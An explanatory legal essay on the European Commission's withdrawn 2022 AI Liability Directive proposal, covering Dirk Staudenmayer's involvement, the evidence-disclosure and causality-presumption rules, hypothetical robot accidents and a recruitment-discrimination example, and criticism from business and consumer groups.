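# Dirk Staudenmayer and the European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive

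## Who Staudenmayer is and what problem the proposal addressed

Dirk Staudenmayer is a lawyer who headed the contract law unit in the justice department of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. He held that post while the Commission was working out how people should get compensation when an artificial intelligence system harms them. On 28 September 2022 the Commission published its proposal for an AI Liability Directive (AILD). A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, before it became law.

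Anyone in the EU who suffers damage through another person's carelessness can generally sue under national law. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) responded to the worry that such claims become much harder to win when the carelessness causes damage through an AI system, because the claimant then has to show what happened inside the system. The directive would have kept the existing grounds for suing and changed only how claims are proved. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed a causal link until the defendant disproved it.

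### Staudenmayer's public record

Staudenmayer studied law in Germany and France and took his doctorate in Bonn. His other posts at the Commission included assistant to a director-general and head of the unit for financial services and redress. He has also taught as an honorary professor at the University of Münster and written on contract, consumer and IT law. These details come from the speaker biographies in *Liability rules for the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the event page of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, for an online panel on 18 March 2021. Staudenmayer headed the contract law unit then and still did in January 2022.

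Staudenmayer joined people from Google, Vodafone and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, on the CERRE panel to debate a report on the gaps in liability rules for AI. CERRE streamed the discussion, but its event page has no summary of his remarks.

His next recorded appearance was on 27 January 2022, seventeen days after the Commission closed its public consultation on AI liability. The European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Experts with a Platform to Discuss AI and Product Liability* (2022) describes a webinar where he and Mark Beamish, an official from the Commission's internal market department, talked with the legal scholars who had drafted the institute's response to that consultation. They discussed how to prove causation when AI does harm directly or indirectly, and whether some AI is so dangerous that its operator should be liable regardless of fault. They also discussed how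 reversing the burden of proof differs from merely presuming that the defendant breached a duty of care. The Commission then faced choices on all these points, but the institute's account does not include Staudenmayer's position on any of them.

He also gave a lecture in Prague titled "Ongoing Commission work on AI liability: what are the issues?" at an event called *Autonomous Vehicles and AI*. The abstract describes him as "involved in drafting European legislation on AI liability", which is the clearest statement of his role. It is undated, but the wording suggests that he spoke before the proposal came out.

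On 17 November 2022, seven weeks after the proposal's publication, Staudenmayer gave a talk titled "Commission initiatives dealing with AI liability" at the start of a two-day colloquium in Münster. The programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for AI* (2022), describes the colloquium as the first expert event on the proposals and gives only the title of his talk. The speakers after him were mostly professors of private law, followed by a panel with a German justice ministry official, an insurers' representative and a consumer advocate.

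The colloquium's papers appeared the next year as a book, *Liability for AI* (2023), which Staudenmayer edited with Sebastian Lohsse and Reiner Schulze, law professors at Münster. The three had also edited a 2019 volume, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*. Lohsse and colleagues wrote the 2023 book's twenty-page opening chapter, "Opening a new chapter of adapting European private law to the digital transition".

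All this places Staudenmayer close to the drafting and makes him one of the people who explained the proposal to outsiders. It is not enough to attribute a particular clause or argument to him, and the published reasoning for the AILD is the Commission's.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the driver of a street sweeper is looking at his phone and hits a baby stroller. The parents sue. Under ordinary fault-based liability, they have to show that the driver breached a duty of care, that they or the child suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. They carry the burden of proof, so if the judge cannot tell whether the driver was looking at the road, they lose. But a case like this is not very hard to prove. People saw him with the phone, every judge knows what a careful driver does, and nobody needs an expert to explain how looking away from the road can cause a collision.

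National and EU law sometimes do not require fault. Under strict liability, a person who uses something dangerous for their own purposes bears the loss if the danger causes harm, however careful they were. Product liability is a form of strict liability in which the producer pays for damage caused by a defective product. The claimant has to prove the defect and that it caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

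*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, describes a hypothetical accident with no driver. An autonomous cleaning robot hits a stroller standing in front of an advertising banner with similar colours, and the baby is slightly hurt. The accident could have several causes. The robot's vision model may have taken the stroller for part of the banner. A recent software update may have raised the level of confidence at which the robot treats something as an obstacle, because earlier versions detected too many obstacles and left streets dirty. The supplier may have been late with a safety fix, or the city late in installing it. The employee watching the fleet from a control room may have missed the problem. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the vision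 model, or a hacker may have got into the robot's controls.

Each of these explanations points to a different defendant, and the parents have to choose a defendant before they know which explanation is true. With many contributors, the claimant cannot easily say whose conduct to examine, let alone what standard that person should have met.

Autonomy also makes the breach harder to find. No driver was at the controls, so no witness could have seen one make a mistake. The employee in the control room may have been careless at the moment of the collision, but any other carelessness probably happened earlier, when someone chose the training data or decided to skip a test, and the companies involved hold the records of it.

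Opacity then makes causation hard to prove. If the parents do find out that the supplier trained the vision model on poor data, they still have to show that the poor data caused the robot to miss this stroller. Even the model's developers may be unable to trace a given output to a given cause. The Commission singled out this link, between an input for which somebody is responsible and the harmful output, as the one that may be excessively difficult to prove.

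Damage is the least affected of the three elements, because a victim can show that a stroller is broken without knowing who or what broke it. The Commission expected that proving the other two would involve high up-front expenses and longer proceedings than in cases without AI, and that some victims would decide not to claim.

### The Joint Research Centre's cases

The cleaning robot accident is one of three invented accidents in the study. On their presentation slides, Fernández Llorca and colleagues credit the justice department as a collaborator, but nothing there connects Staudenmayer personally to the work.

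They chose the cases by fixed criteria. The technology had to be close to market, meaning that somebody had already tried something similar in realistic conditions. They left out accidents where insurance or strict liability would spare the victim from having to prove fault, which ruled out self-driving cars. They also left out victims who had a contract with the company involved. The remaining cases involved bystanders harmed by mobile robots operating without a human at the controls in places open to other people.

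They then gave the victim's expert the defendant's cooperation, which real victims often lack, including access to technical documentation and the logs from the minutes around the accident. They wanted to see how far the expert could get even with this help.

The expert can establish a fair amount about the cleaning robot. The stroller is missing from its list of detected objects, the raw sensor data looks sound, which makes jamming unlikely, and the robot kept moving forward. This might be enough as initial (*prima facie*) evidence that the robot was at fault. But the expert cannot rule out that the stroller's brake was off and it rolled into the robot. The defendant may also be able to show that the same robot stops as it should in almost the same scene with slightly different light.

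That last difficulty comes from how such systems learn. They pick up statistical patterns from examples, with no model of cause and effect. A tiny change in input can produce a quite different output in situations that the examples covered badly. A successful re-run therefore proves little about the accident, but a court may still find it persuasive.

In the second case, a delivery drone is landing when a child from the house next door runs towards it. The drone hits the child, loses stability and crashes into a parked car. Whether an expert can explain the accident depends heavily on how the engineers built the drone. If separate components handle detection and flight control, the expert can check whether the child was on the list of detected obstacles. If not, that is evidence of a fault or defect, and perhaps grounds for presuming the causal link. If the child was on the list, the expert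 can examine the planned path, the wind readings and the rotor speeds, and may be able to reconstruct the accident. But if a single model controls the whole drone, turning camera images directly into rotor commands, there is no list to check. The expert may then find correlations between possible causes and the crash without being able to establish that any of them caused it.

In the third case, a primary school uses a social robot to help autistic children. In one version, the robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin and strikes the child. In another, it hits an autistic child who moves unexpectedly. In a third, a child without autism who regularly plays with it becomes dependent on it and withdraws from other people. Because the robot adapts to the children it meets, a court might find that its manufacturer could not have foreseen its behaviour. The harm to the child who withdraws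 develops slowly and has many possible causes, so this is the only case where even the damage would be hard to establish.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that liability rules should change to lighten the burden on victims, but said that how best to do this remained an open question. The cases support the first conclusion reasonably well. They show, in enough detail for an engineer to dispute, how a deserving claimant could lose even when all the logs are available. They cannot show how often this happens, because the accidents are hypothetical and the selection criteria excluded the easier routes to compensation. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also state that their views are not the Commission's official position.

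A more awkward gap is that the study deals almost entirely with machines that injure people or break things, and leaves out harm from software alone. Product liability law largely covers such injuries, but the AILD's most distinctive contribution was to claims such as discrimination. On those, the study offers little beyond a remark that similar problems of proof arise in anti-discrimination law.

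The authors also observe that complexity and autonomy are not unique to AI, although the Commission listed both, together with opacity, as reasons for AI-specific rules. Any difficulty caused by a long supply chain also affects the victim of a conventional machine with forty subcontractors, so the case for treating AI separately has to rest mainly on opacity and unpredictable behaviour.

### The package of September 2022

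The Commission was concerned about businesses as well as victims. It expected national judges to stretch existing rules as they saw fit to help sympathetic claimants in AI cases, leaving companies unable to predict or insure their liability. It also expected governments to start legislating separately, and pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned plans to clarify liability. In a 2020 survey, companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so ranked liability as the most relevant external obstacle, at 43%. The Commission forecast, based on an economic study it had ordered, that its preferred approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025.

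The Commission's solution was to divide the work among three proposed laws. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to prevent harm. It sets duties for those who develop and use AI systems, enforced through checks, monitoring and fines, but it doesn't provide compensation for people who are harmed anyway. For compensation, the Commission made two proposals on the same day. One was a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the 1985 law that makes producers liable without fault for defective products. The revised version, which the EU adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and AI. The other was the AILD, for fault claims under national law. According to the European Commission's *Fragen und Antworten* (2022), a set of questions and answers released with the proposal, the aim was for victims of AI to get compensation just as they would if something else had caused the damage.

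The two liability laws overlap in a case like the cleaning robot. The parents could sue the manufacturer over a defect under the PLD, or sue the city for failing to install an update, which would be a fault claim covered by the AILD. The AILD would also have covered a case in which a company's recruitment software automatically rejects a woman's application because of her sex. She has no injury or property damage, and the company did not produce the software, so the PLD, which covers only certain types of damage, is of little use to her. The AILD was meant for fault claims against anyone, including both providers and users of a system, and for any type of damage that national law compensates. The Commission mentioned discrimination and violations of privacy or personal dignity. Businesses and public bodies could also have relied on the AILD, whereas the PLD mainly protects individuals.

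Two limits narrowed this reach. The AILD created no new right to compensation, so easier proof would not have helped a victim who had no claim under existing law. It also applied only where the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If a recruiter had read the software's score and then turned the woman down, the AILD would not have applied, because in the Commission's view the harm could be traced to a human decision in the usual way. This is a large exception, since many companies keep a person somewhere in the process. A recruiter who approves the software's ranking in a few seconds is not obviously easier to hold to account than the software.

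The Commission's withdrawal removed only the part of the package that dealt with fault claims. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, has called the withdrawal a mistake. According to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, the AI Act still covers prevention, while injured people must rely on the new PLD and on general tort and contract law. The rejected applicant can still sue the employer under existing national and EU discrimination law, which has its own rules on the burden of proof, but without the disclosure orders and the presumption that the AILD would have added.

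## How courts could order evidence about high-risk AI to be disclosed

A job applicant who suspects that recruitment software rejected her because of her sex would struggle to prove it, because the employer and the software's developer hold nearly all the evidence. The AI Act requires companies to keep records about high-risk AI systems, but the version under negotiation in 2022 gave injured people no right to see them. Article 3 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose these records.

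### Who could ask, and for what

Under the European Commission's text, anyone who had already sued could ask a court to order disclosure. A "potential claimant", meaning a person or company still considering a claim, could also do so, but only after asking for the evidence directly and being refused. Heirs, insurers that had taken over a victim's rights, and organisations acting for several victims could also bring claims.

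The court could order the system's provider, its user, or a company that had taken on the provider's duties, such as an importer selling the system under its own name, to disclose evidence. The order had to concern a specific high-risk system suspected of causing the damage, and it could cover only evidence that the recipient had. Companies without duties under the AI Act were exempt, since the Commission assumed they would have no access to the records.

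A potential claimant also had to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The Commission did not define "plausible", but EU law had used the word before. A 2014 directive on compensation for victims of cartels contains nearly the same test, as Kullas and Harta (2024) point out in *AI Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has read the German version of that test as requiring some probability, though not an overwhelming one, based on concrete evidence.

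A court could order a company that the claimant had not sued to disclose evidence, but only if the claimant had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)* (Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues, 2023) applies this condition to orders against defendants as well. The wording of the proposed directive's article allows that reading, but the Commission's explanatory memorandum limits the condition to companies outside the lawsuit, which makes more sense.

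Claimants could also ask the court to make a company preserve evidence, but under the draft only if they had already sued. A potential claimant could ask to see the logs but could not ask the court to stop the company from deleting them, although evidence is probably most at risk in the months before a lawsuit.

Under the proposal, courts would have to limit every order to what was necessary and proportionate. For example, the Commission said a court could order disclosure of only the parts of a data set that the claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. Courts would also have to weigh trade secrets and other confidential information, and could restrict who read the documents or attended the hearings. Member states would have to give companies a way to challenge an order.

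### The penalty for disobeying an order

If a defendant disobeyed a disclosure or preservation order, the court had to presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care in the way the missing evidence was meant to prove. For instance, if an employer withheld the logs of how it had used its recruitment software, the court would presume that it had ignored the instructions for use. The employer could rebut this presumption with contrary evidence.

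The Commission proposed the presumption to speed up cases by letting them continue without the documents. National courts can already enforce their orders, but enforcement takes time and may cost the victim money. The claimant would still have had to connect the breach to the software's output, though a separate presumption of causality might have helped with that.

Staudenmayer had discussed such a presumption at the European Law Institute's webinar in January 2022. The Commission chose a narrow version. It expressly ruled out a presumption against a company that refused a victim's private request, so the company risked nothing by refusing. The presumption also did not apply to a company outside the lawsuit. Under the draft's wording, it did not even apply to a company that disobeyed a court order before the victim had sued, so the court would have had to use the slower enforcement that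 the Commission wanted to avoid.

A defendant might also have preferred the presumption to disclosure. If the documents would have revealed several breaches, or the same breach affecting thousands of other applicants, losing on one point in one case could have cost less than disclosing them.

### Why the rule stopped at high-risk systems

Article 3 depended on the AI Act for the evidence that courts could order to be disclosed. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2023), providers have to meet requirements on risk assessment, data quality, logging and technical documentation before they can put a high-risk system on the market. An expert would want the resulting records after an accident or a suspicious rejection. The Commission also expected companies to keep these records more carefully if a court might ask for them.

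The AI Act does not require comparable records for AI systems that are not high-risk. The Commission argued that extending disclosure to these systems would create an expectation that their operators document everything to the same standard, which it considered disproportionate.

This is a good reason not to make companies with low-risk AI create new records, but a weaker reason to let them withhold records they already have. Article 3 only covered evidence at a company's disposal. Kullas and Harta, who criticise much of the article, suggest considering disclosure for all AI systems, because victims of systems that aren't high-risk have the same trouble getting evidence.

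When European Commission staff updated the draft in July 2024 to match the final AI Act, they changed the cross-references in Article 3 and replaced "user" with "deployer". They kept the disclosure mechanism and its limit to high-risk systems.

### The rejected applicant goes to court

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) lists recruitment systems among the potentially harmful AI products that companies were starting to use. It acknowledges that no court had yet decided a case showing the problems the AI Liability Directive was meant to solve. The following case is therefore invented, as were the accidents the Joint Research Centre described.

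Suppose a woman applies for an accounting job late one evening and receives a rejection four minutes later. A man from her course with almost the same CV gets an interview. She suspects that software made the decision and writes to the employer, which is the system's user, and to the provider.

She asks the employer for the log entries on her application, the instructions for use, and a record of the data it entered into the system. These requests match the duties an employer would have. *Regulating AI systems (Part 2)*, a guide for employers by the law firm CMS, predicts that disclosure will focus on whether the employer followed the instructions and entered appropriate data. She asks the provider for the documentation of the training data and any tests comparing results for men and women. Both companies refuse, and the provider adds that its test results are trade secrets.

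She can now ask a court to order disclosure without suing anyone. The four-minute reply suggests an automated decision, and the man's interview suggests that her sex may have mattered. It is hard to predict whether a judge would find her claim plausible on this evidence. One comparison is weak evidence of discrimination, since the man may have had better references, and a cautious judge might want several similar cases. A judge who followed the German cartel test might accept the comparison because it is at least concrete.

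If the judge accepts it, the order will probably be narrower than her request. The employer might have to hand over the instructions and the log entries for her application. The provider might have to disclose the parts of its documentation that deal with sex and training data, but not the source code. Its disclosure might be limited to her lawyer and a named expert.

The documents could also lead the claimant to drop her case against the employer. If the log shows that a recruiter made the final decision, the claim falls outside the AILD. If it shows that the employer did everything the instructions required, she has reason to pursue the provider instead. The Commission considered this a benefit for companies too, because victims would drop weak claims and avoid suing the wrong defendant.

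CMS notes that Germany's Federal Labour Court treats compensation claims under section 15(1) of the country's equal treatment act as contractual, and the AILD covered only non-contractual claims. In Germany, she would therefore have had to bring a separate tort claim to get the documents and then use them in her discrimination claim, which is an awkward route for a kind of harm the Commission specifically wanted to cover.

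### Objections from business and from cep

Companies worried most that a competitor could, in theory, invent a grievance to get a look at their products. Eurochambres' *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), a position paper from the European association of chambers of commerce, warns that the disclosure rule could become a "bottomless pit". The association wanted a separate, stricter article on trade secrets, with explicit protection for information such as security and access controls.

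Kullas and Harta share the worry about competitors. They add that asking for disclosure before a lawsuit carries less financial risk than suing, and that nobody knows exactly what "plausible" means.

The Commission designed the proportionality test to prevent blanket requests. A judge with the power to limit disclosure to the relevant pages and a few named people can stop most speculative requests. But Eurochambres's concern about security information is reasonable, because Article 3 spelled out the power to protect documents during proceedings only for trade secrets, even though judges had to weigh all confidential information before making an order.

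Kullas and Harta also object that only claimants could ask for disclosure. They consider this a breach of equality of arms, the principle that both sides in a trial should have comparable procedural means. The employer in the example might want the applicant's correspondence with other employers, which Article 3 gave it no way to obtain. The cartel directive and the EU directive on representative actions both let defendants ask for disclosure. The Commission explained at length why victims need access to companies' records, but that doesn't justify denying defendants access to victims' records. The objection seems right, and an extra paragraph in Article 3 would have met it.

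Kullas and Harta's complaint about national procedure is harder to settle. Many member states don't generally require parties to disclose evidence to an opponent, and some German authors compared Article 3 to American pre-trial discovery. Kullas and Harta accept that EU law already requires disclosure in cartel, intellectual property and representative cases, but they call it disproportionate to make every member state offer it before a lawsuit. They would also have let each state choose its own penalty for disobeying a disclosure order, as the cartel directive does, because a state without presumptions against a party who disobeys would have to create special procedures for AI cases or rewrite its general rules.

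The Commission replied that national legal systems already contained disclosure and rebuttable presumptions, and that it had chosen the least intrusive tools. This argument is stronger for the penalty for non-disclosure than for disclosure before a lawsuit, which was new in several countries. Still, this early access was the most useful part of Article 3 for someone who did not yet know whether to sue the employer or the provider. Kullas and Harta themselves agree that it would help victims identify the responsible company and discourage hopeless claims. Leaving it to the member states would have respected their procedural traditions, but an applicant's chances would have depended on where she lived.

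### Objections from consumer advocates

Consumer groups thought the rule offered too little. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) argues in its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) that ordinary people would fail the plausibility test. A person hit by a malfunctioning robot can describe what happened, but someone whose insurer uses software to look for signs of fraud in customers' faces cannot easily show that it works less well on dark skin, because the evidence is in the documents she is asking for. vzbv observes that the AILD would therefore help least with non-material harm such as discrimination, where it was supposed to go further than the PLD.

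The victim also had to show that the system was high-risk. The AI Act requires providers to mark such systems, but with software the mark may appear only in the accompanying documents, which a rejected applicant never sees.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an even earlier obstacle. A woman who never sees the advertisement for a better-paid job does not know that she has lost anything, so she has no reason to ask for evidence and Article 3 could not help her. The final AI Act may help people who at least know that they were turned down. According to BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the Act introduces a right to an explanation of decisions based primarily on high-risk AI.

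Even a successful request might leave the victim with hundreds of pages that she cannot interpret. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the AILD replaced the burden of proving fault with a burden of obtaining and understanding evidence. vzbv adds that the Commission's impact assessment assumed that outside experts would analyse the material, and the victim would have to risk paying for them. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, expected companies to challenge disclosure orders and force victims into a long legal battle before they saw any evidence.

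The Commission's best reply to the consumer groups' criticism is that victims could act together through consumer organisations. It proposed adding the AILD to the list of laws under which these organisations can bring representative actions, and vzbv welcomed this. An organisation can hire one expert for hundreds of applicants and collect enough rejections to show a pattern. That would make it easier to show that a claim is plausible and lower the cost for each victim, at least where many people had the same complaint. The criticism still holds for a single victim with a small claim.

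### The disclosure rule that became law

Although the Commission withdrew the AILD, a similar rule survives in Article 9 of the revised PLD. In a conference talk, *Wilder Westen nach der Rücknahme der KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, the German lawyers Meyer and Krumm (2025) explain that under this rule a claimant who makes a plausible case can obtain evidence, and that if the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The Commission said in its questions and answers, as reproduced by EUbusiness, that it used similar tools and wording in both directives so that victims would find them consistent.

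Article 9 is broader than Article 3 in that it covers all products, not just high-risk AI. This makes the Commission's case for the high-risk limit look weaker, since it proposed both rules on the same day and was evidently willing to let courts order the maker of a simple household appliance to disclose evidence. But Article 9 applies only between the parties to a lawsuit, so a victim cannot use it to decide whom to sue or to get documents from anyone outside the case.

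The adopted text of Article 9 also addresses two complaints about Article 3. Defendants who show that they need evidence from claimants can request it, which answers the equality of arms objection. Courts can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This should make it harder for defendants to overwhelm claimants with raw log files, though it does not replace an expert.

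Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In autumn 2025, Meyer and Krumm noted that Germany still had to adapt its product liability act. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has passed its own law. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so it will take some time to see how judges interpret "plausible" in AI cases.

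## How the presumption of causality would work

The rejected job applicant could lose even with a full set of documents. The documents may show that the provider trained its recruitment software on poor data, but she also has to show that the poor data led the software to reject her. The developers themselves may be unable to trace that link. Article 4 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have let her rely on a presumption of that link instead of proving it, under conditions that critics found too complicated.

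### The two causal links

When someone's carelessness causes damage through an AI system, the causal chain has two links. The first runs from the defendant's fault to the system's output, or its failure to produce one, and the second runs from there to the damage. In the applicant's case, the first link connects the poor data to the rejection, and the second connects the rejection to whatever she lost because of it.

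Under the European Commission's text, courts would have presumed only the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

The Joint Research Centre's hypothetical accidents illustrate the difference. If the cleaning robot's supplier had skipped a safety test, the parents might have used the presumption to link the skipped test to the robot's failure to stop. But the presumption would not have helped them rebut the suspicion that the stroller's brake was off and the stroller rolled into the robot, because that concerns how the child got hurt. It would also have done little for the child who slowly became dependent on the school robot, because the hardest thing to prove in that case is how the robot's behaviour affected the child.

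### The three conditions

The claimant first had to establish fault, meaning that the defendant, or someone for whom the defendant was responsible, had breached a duty of care under EU or national law. If the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order, the court could presume such a breach and then rely on it when applying the presumption of causality.

A breach counted only if the duty was "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The Commission gave the example of a company that ignores instructions for use meant to prevent injuries, after which somebody gets injured. An injured person could not have relied on a provider's failure to file required documents with an authority, because the filing rule does not exist to prevent injuries.

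The breach also had to be reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to have influenced the output. Suppose an operator who has to keep a robot within a certain area lets it leave, and it causes damage outside. A judge can see, without knowing anything about the robot's software, that the breach probably influenced the output.

The presumption would have helped claimants more in some countries than in others, because the AILD left the general standard of proof to national law. Accepting a reasonable likelihood is a large concession where courts demand near certainty. It matters less where claimants only have to show that something is more likely than not, because a claimant who can show a reasonable likelihood may have almost proved the causal link anyway.

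Finally, the claimant had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage. If she did all this, the draft required the court to presume the remaining causal link, using the word "shall". The Commission's questions and answers, as reproduced by EUbusiness, use only "can".

### The duties that counted

For high-risk AI systems, the Commission tied fault to the AI Act. A claimant suing a provider had to show a breach of at least one of these duties:

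- to use training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria
- to meet the Act's transparency requirements in the system's design
- to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively
- to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- to correct a system that breaks the rules immediately, or withdraw or recall it.

In judging this, courts had to consider the provider's risk management, including any safety measures it had decided against.

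The list was closed, and it left out the duties to keep logs and technical documentation. A provider that had unlawfully kept no logs would have had none to disclose, so it would not have disobeyed a disclosure order by failing to produce them. Its failure to keep logs would not have triggered the presumption of causality either. The victim would have depended on whether national law dealt with the problem.

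It is also strange that the closed list applied only to providers of high-risk systems. For other systems, a claimant could rely on any suitable duty of care under EU or national law. In practice the difference might have been small, since "appropriate" accuracy and robustness cover much of what a careful developer would do.

The Commission named two kinds of breach by users of high-risk systems, such as the employer. A user might fail to follow the instructions for use, including by not monitoring or suspending the system when necessary, or might give it data that was irrelevant to its purpose. Other duties also counted, such as one that national law might impose on a company to choose a system with particular characteristics for a certain task. When Commission staff updated the draft in July 2024, they listed failure to monitor or suspend the system separately and added that input data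 also had to be sufficiently representative.

### A claim that succeeds

Suppose the court-ordered documents show that the provider trained its software on ten years of hiring decisions by firms that rarely employed women as accountants, and that it never checked the data for bias. Suppose also that national law lets the applicant claim damages from the provider for discrimination.

The AI Act's data criteria include a check for bias, so the provider has breached one of the listed duties. The check exists partly to prevent discrimination, which is the harm she complains of. According to the provider's test records, the software scored women lower than men with comparable CVs. This makes it reasonably likely that the poor data influenced her score. She doesn't have to identify which past decisions or parts of her CV lowered it.

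She still has to connect the rejection to her damage. The employer's log shows that the software sent the rejection before anyone had read her application. That should be enough if she claims compensation for the discriminatory treatment itself and national law recognises such damage. If she claims the salary she would have earned, she has to prove that she would have got the job after an interview, and Article 4 does not help her prove that.

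The court now presumes that the poor data led to her rejection. The provider can try to rebut this by running her application again with a man's name. A higher score would strengthen her case, while an unchanged score would help the provider, although her CV might still reveal her sex in other ways, such as through membership of a women's football team. The provider could also try to show that the software rejected everyone without a certain qualification. If she had that qualification and the provider has no other explanation, she wins on causation, and because she has proved the fault and the damage, she wins the case.

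### A claim that fails

Now suppose she sues the employer instead. The employer breached the instructions for use by skipping one of the required monthly checks of a sample of rejections for bias. These checks were meant to prevent discrimination. As before, the log proves that the software rejected her without human involvement.

But the check was due three weeks after her rejection. Skipping it could not have influenced a decision that the software had already made, so the court would not apply the presumption. If the employer had also skipped earlier checks, she could have argued that one of them would have revealed the problem in time.

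Her claim would have failed even sooner if the employer had followed the instructions, entered suitable data and met its other duties of care. The AILD would not have helped her against a careful employer, even if the software plainly discriminated.

### Exceptions and rebuttal

A defendant could avoid the presumption for a high-risk system by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to document their systems well and disclose the records. For example, a provider might give the claimant's expert its test results and access to the software, then argue that she no longer needs the presumption.

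The exception was therefore in tension with the disclosure rule, because the more evidence she obtained under Article 3, the easier it became to deny her the presumption under Article 4. The Commission even suggested that the records required by the AI Act might sometimes be enough to prove causation. If courts had accepted this argument readily, the presumption would rarely have applied to high-risk systems, since their providers all have to keep such records. Even with the logs and technical documentation, the Joint Research Centre's expert could not always establish the cause.

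Kullas and Harta object that the exception is too hard on defendants. They consider the presumption and its three conditions appropriate, because AI systems are complex and opaque. But they think a defendant would find it very hard to prove what evidence and expertise a claimant can access, especially with no right to request evidence from her. They also find it completely unclear what "sufficient" and "reasonably" mean. This vagueness is a problem for both sides, but the burden of proof seems less unfair, since a provider at least knows which documents it has handed over, although it may not know whether the claimant can afford someone to interpret them.

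For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. The claimant would not have had to explain how the system worked or why this made proof difficult. Assuming the Joint Research Centre's delivery drone is not high-risk, a court might have refused the presumption if an expert could check the drone's components separately. It would have had more reason to grant the presumption if a single model controlled the whole drone. This would have given companies a reason to build systems that experts can examine.

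The proposal gave private individuals more protection. Someone who bought a robot lawnmower and simply switched it on would not have faced the presumption. It could have applied if they had materially interfered with how the mower operated, or if they had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so, for example by ignoring the instructions about where to use it. The drafting is untidy, because the AI Act's definition of a user leaves out private individuals, but the relevant paragraph of the proposal refers to any defendant and so probably covers them.

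Any defendant could also have rebutted the presumption, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage. Proving that something else caused it would have worked too. Rebuttal would have been fairly easy when a breach came too late to contribute to the damage, but much harder when nobody could explain the AI system's output.

### Why this was not a full reversal

Staudenmayer and the scholars at the European Law Institute's webinar in January 2022 discussed how reversing the burden of proof differs from presuming a breach of duty, a distinction that also matters for causation.

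Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, covering fault and causation, the provider would have had to prove that it had taken proper care or that any carelessness had not caused the applicant's rejection. If the evidence left the judge unsure whether the provider had checked its data for bias, the provider would have lost, whereas under the AILD the applicant would have lost unless the provider had disobeyed a disclosure order on that point.

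The Commission rejected a reversal of the burden of proof because it feared that higher liability risks would discourage companies from developing and using AI. Member states could still have kept or adopted one, since the AILD set only a minimum standard.

Kullas and Harta nevertheless say that the presumption results in a reversal of the burden of proof. This is a fair description for the link from fault to output, because once the claimant has met the conditions, the company loses on that point if nobody can find out what happened inside the system. But she has to meet those conditions first, and a true reversal would have spared her much of that work.

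### The obstacle course

Frederico Oliveira da Silva, a senior legal officer at the consumer organisation BEUC, spoke on the panel at the Münster colloquium that Staudenmayer opened. His contribution to the University of Münster volume is titled "EU AI liability proposal: An obstacle course for consumers". In the press article *Regulating the future*, he also objected to the proposal's link with the AI Act because he thought the link added to what consumers would have to prove.

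The recruitment example supports Staudenmayer. Before the applicant can use the presumption, she has to know whether the software is high-risk and whether the defendant is its provider or its user. She then has to find a breach of the right kind of duty and argue that it probably affected the output. Fault and damage depend on national law, many of the duties come from the AI Act, and the presumption would have come from the AILD. A lawyer could work through these steps, but the time would add to her legal costs.

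Tort scholars also objected that the revised PLD already offered similar help to people suing manufacturers over injuries and damaged private property. The AILD would therefore have mattered mainly for other losses, such as violations of privacy or dignity and some purely financial harm. That is a modest gain for so much extra law, although it includes the kind of discrimination claim for which the applicant most needs help.

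Consumer advocates also thought that the Commission had eased the wrong part of the burden of proof. vzbv agreed with the Commission's analysis of the problem but concluded that the proposal could not make lawsuits easier or affordable for consumers. After the proposal was withdrawn, BEUC's *Joint letter* with civil society groups argued that most victims know that something has harmed them but cannot tell which part of the supply chain is responsible. A presumption that applies only after the claimant has proved a particular company's fault would not help many of them. The letter, also published by the digital rights organisation CDT (2025), called for a "fairer, simpler path to compensation", though its signatories regretted losing the proposal.

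Staudenmayer is not known to have published a reply to these criticisms. The Commission says it was seeking a compromise. Its public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easier proof and liability without fault. Businesses were divided. Easing the burden of proof had more support among them than liability without fault, particularly from smaller companies, but they warned against shifting the burden completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least intrusive tool and planned to review later whether victims needed more. Eurochambres still worried about disproportionate burdens on developers and the effects on national liability law.

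That the presumption was a compromise is a reasonable answer to the complaint that it was too weak. Nobody could have satisfied both the consumer groups and the companies, and a rule that helps with one difficult link is better than no help. But it is a poor answer to the complaint about complexity, because a compromise can be short. Most of the complications came from the closed list of AI Act duties and the separate treatment of different systems and defendants. The Commission could have required only a relevant breach, a reasonable likelihood that the breach mattered, and excessive difficulty in proving the rest.

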